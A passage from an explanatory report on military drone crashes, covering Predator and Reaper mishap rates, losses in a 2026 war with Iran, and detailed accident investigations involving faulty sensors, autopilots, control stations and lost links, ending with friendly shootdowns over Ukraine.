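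Predators accounted for 102 of the Class A crashes, the Army's smaller Hunter for 26 and the Reaper for 22, according to AFP (2014). The Air Force had bought 269 Predators, and the Post calculated that 40% of them had crashed in Class A accidents and another 8% in Class B. Forty percent is about 108 aircraft, slightly more than AFP's 102, presumably because some Predators crashed before September 2001. By 2015 more than half of the 269 had been in major accidents, according to a later Post article quoted in Roll Call's *When Drones Fall From the Sky*.

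The Post described four recurring problems: pilot error, mechanical defects, unreliable communications links, and a poor ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. Crews lost the link around the time of more than a quarter of the crashes. The Post gave no proportions for the other three problems.

Pilots and the manufacturer disagreed about who was at fault. Frank Pace, an executive at General Atomics, blamed most Predator accidents on pilots' mistakes during landing. In at least five cases, pilots forgot to turn on the system that keeps the drone stable or switched it off by accident, and one pilot crashed a Predator after flying it upside down without realising. But an instructor pilot told an accident board in 2007 that crews knew they were "flying with some defective stuff".

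The Predator's design made both problems worse. It had one engine, one alternator and one propeller, and would crash if any of them failed. Pace said nobody wanted to pay for backup systems on an aircraft that cost less than $4 million, because people had expected the enemy to shoot down many Predators.

Pentagon officials replied that most of the crashes had happened in war, under harsh conditions that were unlikely to occur in the United States. By AFP's count, a small majority of the Class A crashes (56%) did happen in Afghanistan (67) and Iraq (41). Another 47, or 24%, happened in the United States during test and training flights.

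These figures leave out how much the drones flew in each place, so they do not show that war made flying more dangerous. If 80% of the flying had been over Afghanistan and Iraq (an invented figure), drones there would have crashed less often per hour than drones elsewhere.

Nobody had died in a US military drone accident when the Post published its findings, partly because of luck. In August 2011 a Predator hit two housing compounds in Jalalabad, Afghanistan, and started a fire. Five days earlier an Army Shadow had struck the wing of a C-130 transport plane, whose crew landed with fuel pouring from the gash.

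### Accidents per flight hour

To compare aircraft that fly different amounts, the Air Force divides the number of Class A mishaps by the hours flown and multiplies by 100,000. In fiscal year 2017, which ran from October 2016 to September 2017, the Reaper fleet had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 hours, according to Air Force Times (2018). Its rate was therefore

4 ÷ 292,000 × 100,000 = 1.37

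The table below compares this with rates from the Post, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, and two later Air Force Times articles (2022 and 2024).

| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | First dozen years | 13.7 | The Washington Post |
| Predator | 2009 to 2014 | 4.79 | The Washington Post |
| Reaper | Five years to 2014 | 3.17 | The Washington Post |
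| F-16 fighter | Five years to 2014 | 1.96 | The Washington Post |
| F-15 fighter | Five years to 2014 | 1.47 | The Washington Post |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2011 | 3.8 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2016 | 3.58 | Air Force Times |
| Reaper | Fiscal 2017 | 1.37 | Calculated above |
| All crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2021 | 0.94 | Air Force Times |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 | Air Force Times |
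| All crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 | Air Force Times |

The Predator's Class A mishap rate fell by almost two-thirds, but the number of crashes each year may hardly have changed because the aircraft flew much more. The early rate of 13.7 per 100,000 flight hours would produce about 11 mishaps over the 79,000 hours flown in fiscal 2007, and the later rate of 4.79 would also produce about 11 over the 239,000 hours flown in fiscal 2011. The early rate is a twelve-year average, so the true number for 2007 was probably somewhat lower, but crashes still increased far less than flight hours, if they increased at all.

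Rates for all three types were high when the aircraft entered service and later fell, according to the 2018 article in Air Force Times. Air Force officials credited operators' growing experience, and Ken Pascoe, a Safety Center engineer, credited changes to the aircraft and their systems. The average rate for all drones would also have fallen as Reapers replaced Predators, even if neither type had become safer.

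Longer flights can also lower the hourly rate. If many accidents happen during landing, as Pace said, then a drone that stays up for 20 hours logs many fairly safe cruising hours for each risky landing. The Reaper's rate of 3.17 was about 1.6 times the F-16's rate per hour. If a Reaper flight lasted 20 hours and an F-16 flight two, the Reaper would have a Class A mishap about once in 1,600 flights and the F-16 about once in 25,500, a sixteenfold difference. The hourly rate is a better measure of the risk to people living under a drone's patrol area, but people near its runway are better served by the rate per flight.

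In the article that gave the drones' 2011 rate as 3.8, the Safety Center analyst Greg Grigson said this was "currently lower" than the F-16's rate, which is hard to reconcile with the F-16's five-year rate of 1.96. He may have been comparing the drones with the F-16 at a similar age. In fiscal 2023, the drones' rate was still about 2.5 times that of crewed aircraft.

Changes in the definition of a Class A mishap also affect the rates. The Pentagon raised the cost threshold from $1 million to $2 million in October 2009. It later raised the threshold to $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. A mishap that did $1.5 million of damage to a Predator was therefore Class A in 2008 but Class B in 2011.

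The raised threshold for Class A crashes explains little of the fall in the Predator's crash rate. By 2014, about 22 Predators had been in Class B crashes, compared with about 108 in Class A. Even if every Class B crash had happened after the change and would have counted as Class A under the old threshold, the rate would still have fallen by about half.

The $2 million damage threshold for a Class A mishap matters more when comparing different types of aircraft. It is half the value of a $4 million Predator but an eighth of the value of a $16 million Reaper, so a hard landing that the Reaper survives can more easily count as a Class A mishap. Counting only destroyed aircraft would avoid this problem.

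Single-year rates also vary by chance. If the Reaper's true rate in fiscal 2017 had still been 3.17, the Air Force would have expected about nine Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 5%. The improvement was therefore probably real, but one year is not strong evidence of its size.

Chance affects the Global Hawk's crash rate even more, because the fleet is so small. Between fiscal 2012 and May 2018, the Air Force's Global Hawks had one Class A and one Class B mishap, while their yearly hours almost tripled. If the fleet flew 20,000 hours a year (an invented figure), a single crash would raise that year's rate from zero to 5 per 100,000 hours. The Air Force's figures exclude the Navy's version, one of which nose-dived into Maryland's Eastern Shore in June 2012 and started a wildfire.

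### Recent accidents

Between 2021 and April 2026 the Air Force published reports on 12 Reapers lost in accidents, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*. Investigators attributed the losses to mechanical failures or pilots' mistakes.

Four of the more recent losses began with propulsion failures:

- In May 2023 an engine exceeded its operating limits about nine and a half hours into a flight over Africa, and the crew shut it down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*.
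- In November 2023 another Reaper in Africa developed a propulsion fault after takeoff, and its crew made a forced landing, U.S. Air Force investigators reported.
- In December 2024 a coupling failed and disconnected a Reaper's propeller from its engine, according to U.S. Air Force investigators.
- In August 2025 a chafed wire in the fuel control unit starved an engine in the Middle East region, U.S. Air Force investigators found.

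In August 2025, a drone lost engine power 19 hours into its first mission after an engine change. The crew kept control of the aircraft and, after two automatic and two manual restarts failed, chose a flat, isolated piece of ground and landed there. US forces recovered the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest of the $23.6 million aircraft.

The 12 losses are not a full count of serious accidents. If Air Force drones flew about 300,000 hours in fiscal 2023 (roughly what Reapers alone flew in 2017), the rate of 2.91 would mean about nine Class A mishaps that year. Some of those mishaps probably damaged a drone without destroying it, and others may have involved different types or never led to a public report.

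### How many crashes began with a loss of control

No public source counts how many crashes happened after operators lost control. The Post's figure for lost links is the best starting point for an estimate. If crews lost the link in just over a quarter of the 194 Class A crashes, there were about 50 such crashes.

The lost link did not cause all 50 crashes. A satellite connection can break when a drone banks too sharply or drops too quickly, so a crash already under way can cut the link. A complete electrical failure also stops the radio. And since harmless dropouts were common, in some cases the link may have failed shortly before an unrelated accident.

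The figure also leaves out crashes in which the link worked but the aircraft did not do what its crew wanted. Crews told investigators that two Predators lost in 2008 and 2009 had been "possessed". Records of lost links would not necessarily include crashes caused by a malfunctioning flight computer or a control station that sent the wrong commands.

In one case the link clearly failed first, because the fault was on the ground. On 21 July 2008 an Air Force control station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan. When power returned several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed, and their pilots regained control. The third had disappeared. Something must also have gone wrong with that aircraft or its stored instructions, because it should have been circling too.

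Four other Predator losses probably belong in the same group. They are the aircraft that ended its own flight near Balad in February 2009, the two that lost contact in May 2009 and July 2011, and one that disappeared 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar in November 2009. Troops came across the Kandahar aircraft's wreckage five weeks later, seven miles from the base, and investigators traced the crash to a short-circuited alternator cable that had caused a catastrophic electrical failure.

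These five cases are less than 3% of the 194, and there were certainly more such cases. If the link or the control system failed first in a third to a half of the 50 crashes with lost links, that would make roughly 17 to 25 cases, or about one Class A crash in ten. The assumed fractions are guesses, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The estimate also mostly reflects Predators, which made up more than half of the Class A crashes.

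If the one-in-ten share also applied to Reapers, four mishaps a year, as in fiscal 2017, would mean about one loss of this kind every two and a half years.

In some of the other crashes, the pilots kept control until impact. Six times between 2006 and 2012, pilots deliberately flew an aircraft with a failing engine into a mountainside, following military guidelines that this was safer than risking a crash onto people near an airfield.

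### Losses in the war with Iran

Enemy fire has recently destroyed far more Reapers than accidents have. The military does not count enemy shootdowns as mishaps, so they do not affect the rates above.

These losses were already growing before the United States went to war with Iran. A Reaper crashed after a Russian fighter collided with it over the Black Sea in March 2023, and the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had shot down two more by February 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Houthis shot down another seven in spring 2025, by Task & Purpose's count.

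US operations against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Published counts of Reaper losses rose quickly, but they did not all count the same thing:

| Published in 2026 | Reapers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | More than a dozen | Hit by Iranian missiles or destroyed on the ground |
| April | At least 16 | Downed over Iran |
| 8 July | 30 | Shot down by Iran |
| 13 August | At least 45 | Lost for any reason during the war |

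The March figure comes from ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026), the April figure from Task & Purpose, and the July figure from ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). The August figure comes from three US officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026).

Before the war the Air Force had about 165 Reapers and the Marine Corps about 20. The Marines had lost none by August, so the Air Force had lost at least 27% of its own fleet in less than six months. It had published reports on only 12 accidental losses in the previous five years.

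The Washington Times (2026) also reported in June that at least 45 Reapers had been lost, but that count covered the whole Middle East since 2017 and included aircraft shot down by the Houthis.

The fullest list of aircraft losses is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October. It lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged, including 49 drones: 45 Reapers, three MQ-1s and one MQ-4C Triton, a Navy relative of the Global Hawk. The MQ-1s were probably Army MQ-1C Gray Eagles rather than Predators, which the Air Force had planned to stop flying by 2018.

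The list takes its figure of 45 Reapers from the August article, so it does not independently confirm that number. Air Force Times (2026) noted that an earlier version was compiled from public sources, without access to classified damage assessments. Despite its title, the list also includes aircraft that the enemy did not hit. US forces destroyed some of them on purpose during a rescue, and TWZ found no indication that hostile fire had brought down the Triton.

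A fourth US official told reporters that an unspecified number of the 45 Reapers had crashed after their communications links failed. Subtracting the 30 shootdowns reported in July from the August total does not give this number, because Iran may have shot down more Reapers in the five weeks between the reports, and fire on the ground had destroyed others.

The official did not explain why the links had failed. Iranian jamming, a technical fault or damage to ground equipment could have caused the failures. A missile hit would also break the link, and a crew whose screens went blank might not be able to tell a hit from a lost link.

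## Accident reports in which controls, sensors or autopilots failed

Accident boards have explained some control failures in far more detail than officials have explained the Reaper link failures during the war with Iran. Six accidents between 2013 and 2023 involved faults in a control, a sensor, an autopilot or a link. In each case the aircraft or its crew had a safeguard, but it relied on an assumption that proved false. Investigators worked out how five of the accidents happened, but the aircraft in the other one, a Predator, disappeared.

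### False attitude data over Lake Ontario

On 12 November 2013, a Reaper of the New York Air National Guard crashed into Lake Ontario on a training flight. It had taken off from Fort Drum, an Army base in northern New York, and its launch crew had handed control to a mission crew in Syracuse. The aircraft carried three navigation units that combined GPS with inertial sensors to measure its position and attitude, meaning how far it was banked and pitched. An autopilot needs the attitude to keep the wings level.

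Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper Accident Report Released* (2014) reports that the mission crew saw warnings of a partial navigation system failure, began the emergency checklist and turned for home. On the way the link failed, and the Reaper started flying its stored route. The crew then disabled their own command link, as the checklist required, so that the launch crew could take over.

While the launch crew were connecting, the navigation system failed again. A few seconds later the autopilot rolled the aircraft to the right until it was upside down, and it entered a flat spin from which nobody could recover it. AviationPros' *Air Force system malfunctions led to November Reaper drone crash* reports that it fell at 5,000 feet a minute and quotes the pilot as saying "I can't recover it".

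*System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the board concluded the failed units had passed invalid attitude data to the autopilot. The board's president, Colonel Dana Hessheimer, gave a slightly different account of the last moments to WAER, a Syracuse radio station. He said the launch crew had already regained control and the pilot had just begun a right turn when the autopilot "zeroed out".

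If Hessheimer meant that the attitude reading dropped to zero, this would explain the roll. In a right turn, an autopilot banks the aircraft until the measured bank angle matches the target angle. With the reading stuck at zero, the two would never match, so the autopilot would keep rolling the aircraft to the right.

The aircraft carried three navigation units to protect it against the failure of any one, but two failed on the same flight, probably for the same reason. The Innovation Trail, a reporting project, obtained the board's report through a Freedom of Information request. According to WAER's (2014) account of the report, General Atomics tested two units from the aircraft in cold conditions, and one failed several times. Three weeks after the crash, the Air Force recorded that this version of the navigation system could fail at low temperatures.

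Hessheimer himself blamed software. He said in UAS Vision's *US Air Force Sent Worldwide Safety Bulletin After MQ-9 Reaper Crash* that the Air Force had identified the problem within two days and that it and the manufacturer, Honeywell, had told Reaper units everywhere to stop using the faulty version. Both explanations could be true if the software could not handle some effect of the cold, but the published accounts do not make that connection.

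A weakness shared by every unit removes most of the benefit of having spares. Suppose an aircraft has three units, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given flight (an invented figure). If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. If one in ten of each unit's failures instead comes from something that disables all three at once, such as cold, the chance rises to about one in 10,000, more than 30 times higher.

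Turning for home, following the stored route and handing the aircraft to the launch crew were sensible responses to a lost link or a single faulty unit, but they all required an autopilot that could keep the aircraft upright. The stored route did avoid populated areas, so the Reaper came down in the lake about 12 miles from the eastern shore and damaged no private property.

A Global Hawk crashed in California in 2017 after a similar failure. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, two of its navigators were off, as standard procedure required after takeoff, and 48 minutes into the flight one of the two still running began to produce false data. The aircraft did not detect the error, rolled almost upside down, dived and broke up near Mount Whitney. A computer that compares two navigators can detect a disagreement, but it needs a third source to determine which is wrong.

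### Watchkeeper and the landing that had not happened

The Reaper's autopilot received false measurements. A British Army Watchkeeper crashed in 2014 because its software misinterpreted real ones.

The Watchkeeper is a reconnaissance drone made by Thales, with a wingspan of about 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kilograms. Its operators send instructions to an onboard computer, which flies the aircraft and normally lands it. They cannot move the control surfaces directly.

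On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was landing a Watchkeeper drone at West Wales Airport. The crew wanted to land early because bad weather was approaching, according to International Business Times UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the drone was still 10 to 15 feet above the runway when it "pitched rapidly nose down" and hit the ground. After a real touchdown, this movement presses the nosewheel onto the runway so that the aircraft can steer.

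The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an investigation of a later crash, explains how the software detects a landing. When the main wheels hit the runway, the aircraft gets an upward jolt, and its nose then drops as the front wheel comes down. The software looks for this combination. In simplified form, it registers a touchdown when

a − q > T

where a is the upward acceleration, q is the rate at which the nose is rising (negative if it is dropping) and T is a fixed threshold.

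A fast enough drop of the nose can wrongly satisfy this test without any jolt. If the threshold is 10, in invented units, a real landing with an acceleration of 6 and a pitch rate of −5 gives 11 and counts as a touchdown. A gust that produces no upward acceleration but pushes the nose down at −11 also gives 11.

After registering a touchdown, the software uses vertical acceleration to check whether the aircraft has bounced back into the air. This check may not catch a false touchdown, because an accelerometer gives the same reading in a steady descent as it does at rest on the ground.

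The software normally tests for touchdown only after laser altimeters show the aircraft less than one metre above the runway, so the test should not yet have started at 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.5 metres). The designers may have set this limit because they knew turbulence could be a problem for the test.

The crew had selected two overrides, FlightGlobal reports. One made the aircraft accept a disagreement between its two laser altimeters. The other, the master override, makes it continue a landing despite almost any fault that would normally trigger a go-around. The Defence Safety Authority recommends the master override when going around would put lives at greater risk. If the software detects an altimeter fault late in an approach with this override on, it stops using both lasers and starts checking for touchdown at 20 metres.

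The limit is 20 metres without the lasers because the aircraft may then have to rely on GPS for its height, which can be wrong by several metres. With a one-metre limit, that error could prevent the software from recognising a real landing. The 20-metre limit prevents this, but it also leaves much more time in which the software could wrongly detect a landing.

A Watchkeeper approaching at its usual speed of about 55 knots in still air descends about 1.5 metres per second on its normal three-degree path. At seven metres it halves its angle of descent, so it takes about 18 seconds to reach the runway from 20 metres, but little more than one second from one metre. With the override on, turbulence could therefore be mistaken for a touchdown over a period more than 13 times as long, and crews were most likely to need the override in bad weather.

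A switch on the main wheels could have prevented the mistake. The Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450, had one, and so did a Watchkeeper prototype. Thales removed it because some of the Hermes switches had failed and because rough landing strips were likely to damage them. The production aircraft has a switch on its nosewheel, but the landing software does not use it, and it only stops the laser and radar from operating on the ground.

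Thales had a reasonable case against relying on a fragile switch alone. It is less clear why the software did not use the existing nosewheel switch as a second source of evidence for touchdown, at least before commanding the nose down. The nosewheel touches down after the main wheels, so its switch could not have confirmed their first contact, but a short delay would have mattered little on a long runway.

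The aircraft's two flight computers probably ran the same landing software, so having a second one would not have prevented the accident either. A monitor switches between the computers when one malfunctions, but this accident could happen without a malfunction in either, because the fault was in the landing rule itself.

The Ministry of Defence did not publish its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* until August 2016. The military safety authority had issued a safety notice in February 2015, but another Watchkeeper crashed while landing at Boscombe Down that November. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) attributes both accidents to the landing software.

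Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, added in the second report that the flawed logic "still carries an undefined safety risk". He wanted evidence that no other conditions could cause a false touchdown. He also objected that Thales's documents called the Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft, which was untrue and had probably led operators to expect too much of it.

The inquiry mentions another known fault in the overrides. The controls for two of them, altitude deviation and ground proximity, were swapped, so a crew that tried to disable one protection would have disabled the other. The inquiry does not link this fault to the 2014 crash, but it would make any use of an override riskier.

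### Commands the pilots did not intend

On 24 November 2015 a wrongly set control station put a Reaper into reverse thrust in mid-air. The aircraft's generator had already failed at about 13:15 Greenwich time, leaving only the battery for electrical power. When the generator failed, a New York Air National Guard crew was flying the aircraft on a mission in US Central Command's region, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia.

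The Reaper was 80 minutes from the crew that had launched it but only 20 minutes from another launch crew. If an aircraft's generator failed, Air Force guidance required its crew to use a closer launch crew when their own was more than 45 minutes away, so the Reaper's crew diverted.

The new launch crew took control at about 14:32, at 14,000 feet. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the mission crew immediately saw the word "beta" on their display. It meant the propeller blades had turned to produce reverse thrust, which pilots normally use to slow the aircraft on the runway. The airspeed fell to about 75 knots, and the Reaper stalled, losing 8,000 feet in less than a minute.

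The launch crew typed a message asking the mission crew to "take it back". The mission crew regained control by satellite just above 6,000 feet, but all three of the flight control assemblies the aircraft needed had failed during the fall. Because the Reaper could not land, an instructor pilot deliberately crashed it in an unpopulated area. Air Combat Command valued the aircraft at $9.9 million.

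The launch crew then reported that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong". A detent is a notch or stop that marks a position on a lever. The station's throttle had one arrangement for the Predator and another for the Reaper, so the same lever position could mean different things for the two aircraft. Investigators thought either a pin in the throttle was in the wrong place or the station's electronic settings were wrong.

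The investigators could not interview the launch crew or recover the wreckage, so they could not determine which error had occurred. The general explanation is still convincing because the crew's message, the "beta" indication and the sudden loss of speed all support it.

The safeguard against a wrongly calibrated station was a checklist. The mission crew told the launch crew which aircraft it was about to receive, and the launch crew was supposed to calibrate its station before taking over. The checklist relied on the launch crew to notice its own mistake. Evidently no automatic check prevented a station with the wrong calibration from taking control.

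The diversion rule also depended on a quick handover. The mission crew's coordinator called the wing's operations center within minutes of the generator failure, but the center's director was unavailable, and the two did not speak until 14:05. By the handover, 77 minutes had passed, nearly enough time for the Reaper to fly back to its original launch crew.

The mission crew calculated that the battery still had enough power for a landing at the diversion airfield. In hindsight, going home might therefore have saved the aircraft. But nobody could have known at 13:15 how long the delay would be, and the rule was sensible for a failure that leaves an aircraft with a limited supply of power.

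US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B, a drone of the same family as the Reaper, in another bad handover on 25 April 2006. The pilot's console froze, and he switched to the camera operator's console without following the checklist, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). A lever there was in its middle position, which had locked the camera's iris. After the switch, the lever controlled the fuel valve, and the same position shut off the engine. The aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house.

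The pilot saw that the Predator B was losing height, but the second console did not show the engine data in the usual place, and it used the same warning tone for every fault. Unsure whether this console had frozen too, he sent the aircraft to its lost-link routine. The aircraft began to fly the stored route, but the routine could not restart the engine, and the aircraft kept sinking until the ground blocked its radio link. Investigators found that the second console had worked throughout, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem.

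The manufacturer had received a warning in July 2004, when a US Coast Guard crew switched consoles on a similar drone and accidentally cut off its fuel, but restarted the engine. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed a change that would block a transfer between consoles if their levers did not match. The Air Force Predator that crashed in March 2016, with its throttle at idle after a console change, evidently lacked this protection.

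In an accident on 10 April 2019, a loose washer short-circuited a Reaper's control module and produced stick commands that no pilot had given. The commands had no effect while the autopilot's hold modes were on, because these modes keep an aircraft at a set altitude, heading or speed. The crew then switched off the hold modes, as their emergency checklist required, and the aircraft began to follow the false commands.

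The checklist was written for a fault in which a pilot can control the aircraft better than the autopilot can. In this accident the autopilot was working and the signal from the stick was false, so disengaging the autopilot, as the checklist instructed, removed the only thing keeping the aircraft steady. Over Lake Ontario, by contrast, the autopilot itself was acting on false data. A crew that sees only warnings may not be able to tell these situations apart, and the right response to one can make the other worse.

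### The command link that returned at Kanoya

On 22 August 2023 a Reaper landed normally at Kanoya, an air base in southern Japan, and crashed onto the same runway 33 seconds later. It had lost its command link just after touchdown and automatically taken off again. When the link returned, the pilot's throttle lever was still set for landing.

U.S. Air Force investigators reconstructed the sequence from recorded data:

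| Greenwich time | What happened | Engine power |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | The wheels touched the runway and the pilot pulled the throttle back | Idle, set by the pilot |
| 02:02:14 | The command link failed | Full, set by the lost-link routine |
| 02:02:23 | The aircraft lifted off | Full, set by the lost-link routine |
| 02:02:29 | The command link returned | Idle, set by the pilot's lever |
| 02:02:33 | The aircraft reached its highest point and stalled | Idle, set by the pilot's lever |
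| 02:02:40 | The pilot pushed the throttle forward and raised the nose steeply | Full, set by the pilot |
| 02:02:44 | The aircraft hit the runway | Full, set by the pilot |

The automatic takeoff is a safeguard for when a Reaper loses its control link while moving fast along a runway. The aircraft applies full power, climbs away from people and buildings, and then flies its emergency mission if the link has not returned. At Kanoya the safeguard worked until the link returned.

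The Reaper was designed to return to the pilot's control as soon as the command link recovered, which is reasonable if the pilot's levers are set for what the aircraft is doing. At Kanoya, they were set to slow the aircraft on the runway, but it was already climbing away. The Reaper would probably have survived if the link had stayed down for longer. A similar problem may have affected the Fire Scout in 2010, when a command reportedly arrived just in time to cancel its return.

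As a standard precaution when the link failed, Reaper launch crews were supposed to set the throttle to match the automatic takeoff, or switch off the ground transmitter so that the link could not return unexpectedly. The sensor operator was also supposed to check the pilot's settings. The crew had 15 seconds between losing the link and regaining it, and did neither.

A loud beep, a red lost-link message and the camera's switch from daylight to infrared all indicated that the link had been lost. The recordings show that the crew realised the aircraft was going around but did not realise that the lost-link routine had started the go-around. The aircraft had already stalled when the pilot advanced the throttle, 11 seconds after the link returned. Pulling the nose up sharply then made the stall worse.

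The investigators named both the lost link and the crew's response as causes. Their criticism of the crew is partly fair, because the pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper, link problems had occurred daily during the deployment, and every landing briefing covered the emergency procedure. But the procedure required two people to recognise a rare event and correct a lever's position within seconds, just after a landing that had seemed normal.

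The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took manual control because the aircraft was too high on its approach. When a Reaper regains a lost link, the pilot's levers resume direct control if the aircraft was landing manually, but not if it was flying automatically. Landing manually was a normal decision, and nothing suggests the pilot made it carelessly, but it exposed the aircraft to a danger that an automatic landing would probably have avoided.

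The link had been unreliable for weeks. Maintenance staff replaced an antenna on the aircraft on 12 August. On 21 August, the day before the crash, they recorded that the antenna was turning too slowly to stay pointed at the ground terminal, which caused lost links. The equipment passed its checks each time.

After the crash, General Atomics found a damaged connector on a cable for that antenna and judged that the cable had been close to complete failure. The damage had forced the crew to use an antenna arrangement less suitable for landing. The ground terminal also had alignment problems and poor fibre-optic connections. The company could not explain why the link came back when it did.

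The checks therefore gave false reassurance, because they showed only that the link could work during the test, not that it would keep working as the aircraft turned, descended and rolled along the runway. Faults recurred after successful tests, which was evidence that the tests were missing something.

### The Predator that vanished in 2017

The Predator that disappeared on 4 September 2017 is the hardest of these cases to explain. It had been flying for about 16 hours when a new crew took over in the same control station. Within a minute they lost the video and the command link. The aircraft had been operating normally, the weather was clear, and the pilot and sensor operator each had around 2,000 hours on the Predator.

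U.S. Air Force investigators said the Predator should have flown its emergency mission, the main safeguard, after losing the link. The aircraft never returned to base. As on other Predators, a single fault may have disabled both the link and the emergency mission.

A Predator lost two weeks earlier had probably suffered such a fault. U.S. Air Force investigators accepted General Atomics's conclusion that the aircraft's primary control module had most likely failed. The same failure would explain the disappearance on 4 September, but no physical evidence connects the two losses.

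The timing of the crew change is suspicious because the new crew might have altered a setting as they sat down, but it could also be a coincidence. If crews change every four hours (an assumed interval), an unrelated fault has a one in 240 chance of occurring in the first minute of a shift. Among 50 losses with unrelated faults, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one happened in the first minute after a crew change.

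The other evidence does not support a mistake by the crew. Maintenance staff inspected the control station and found nothing wrong, and Air Force analysts found no malfunction in its recorded data. But the data did not cover what happened on the aircraft after it stopped transmitting. The Air Force did not appoint the accident board until July 2018, more than ten months after the loss, and nobody had found the wreckage when the board finished its work.

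The Predator may instead have kept flying. Radar controllers and a fighter searched near its last known position and along its emergency route, so they could have missed an aircraft that had gone elsewhere, as the Army's stray Shadow had earlier that year. A sudden failure of the flight computer is more likely, given what had happened to the other Predator in August, but the board did not adopt that explanation and gave the cause as a lost link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons".

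## Drones shot down by their own side over Ukraine in 2023 and 2024

Ukraine and Russia each shot down one of their own drones after losing control of it, and both shootdowns were filmed. On 4 May 2023, Ukrainian air defences shot down a Bayraktar TB2 over Kyiv. On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 Okhotnik combat drone near the front line in eastern Ukraine. Neither country appears to have published an accident report, so the causes are much less certain than those of most American accidents.

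### The Bayraktar over Kyiv

The TB2 is a propeller-driven, Turkish-made reconnaissance drone that can also carry small guided bombs. This one went out of control at about 8 p.m. on a scheduled flight in the Kyiv region, according to the air force statement in Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023). The air force sent mobile fire groups after it. These small teams usually carry machine guns or shoulder-fired missiles on pickup trucks.

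BBC's *Ukraine shoots down own drone over central Kyiv* reports that explosions continued for 15 to 20 minutes near the president's office and that people cheered when the drone fell. Andriy Yermak, the president's chief of staff, said it was an enemy drone. About three hours after the loss of control, the air force announced that the drone was Ukrainian and had probably suffered a technical malfunction.

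Kyiv had good reason to expect an attack. The day before, Russia had accused Ukraine of trying to kill President Putin with drones at the Kremlin. Overnight, Russia had launched attack drones at Kyiv and Odesa, and Ukraine said it had shot down 18 of the 24, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces*.

The War Zone found the air force's explanation plausible but thought the crews might have fired on the TB2 by mistake, since it flies much like some Russian drones. If so, the TB2 may never have been out of control. Yermak's statement is only weak evidence for this, because he could easily have spoken before the air force told him whose drone it was. When the TB2's operators reported the problem would be much better evidence. If they reported it before the first shots, the official account is probably right, but the air force does not seem to have released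 the time of the report.

Nobody was hurt when Ukraine shot down its own Bayraktar drone over Kyiv. EMPR's *How air defence shot down the Bayraktar drone over Kyiv*, citing Mayor Vitali Klitschko, reports that a fire broke out on the first floor of a four-storey shopping centre in the Solomianskyi district. He first reported 150 square metres of destroyed structure, but later that evening said that the blast had broken glass and cladding and left the supports undamaged. A small area also burned in the Pechersk district. Euronews' *Ukraine shoots down its own drone over Kyiv* (2023) described the damaged building as empty.

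Officials attributed all of this to falling drone debris, but some of it may have come from the weapons fired at the drone. The drone appeared to be unarmed, and the shopping centre seemed to be miles from where a missile hit the drone. Debris could still explain the damage, because fuel can explode and, as air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat said in Ukrinform's *Downed Bayraktar TB2 was only drone in Kyiv airspace*, a target flies on for at least a few kilometres before it crashes. But anything the crews fired that missed also had to come down somewhere, as the rockets aimed at the Hellcat did in 1956.

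The air force could have waited for the drone to drift over emptier ground or run out of fuel, although Ihnat said there had been "no other options". A TB2 can stay up for about a day, so waiting could have taken all night, and nobody could have chosen where it came down. Ihnat also said the drone was about five kilometres away from people who filmed it and thought it was overhead. The ground beneath it may therefore have been less crowded than the videos suggest.

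The better argument for shooting down the drone over Kyiv was that it was confusing the city's defences. While it flew, every air-defence crew had to work out whose it was, and Russian drones could have arrived in the meantime. Shooting it down would have done little to protect the people below if it was going to crash in the city anyway.

Ihnat said experts were investigating why the TB2 lost control, but no finding seems to have followed. A broken link alone would not normally explain the loss of control, because the drone should have switched to its lost-link routine. Ukrainian jamming aimed at Russian drones might have contributed, though no official has suggested this.

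### The Okhotnik near Kostiantynivka

The S-70 Okhotnik, or Hunter, is a jet-powered flying wing about 20 metres across. It weighs close to 20 tons, nearly 30 times as much as a TB2. It first flew in August 2019, and Russia intends it to work alongside the Su-57, its most advanced fighter, according to The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024).

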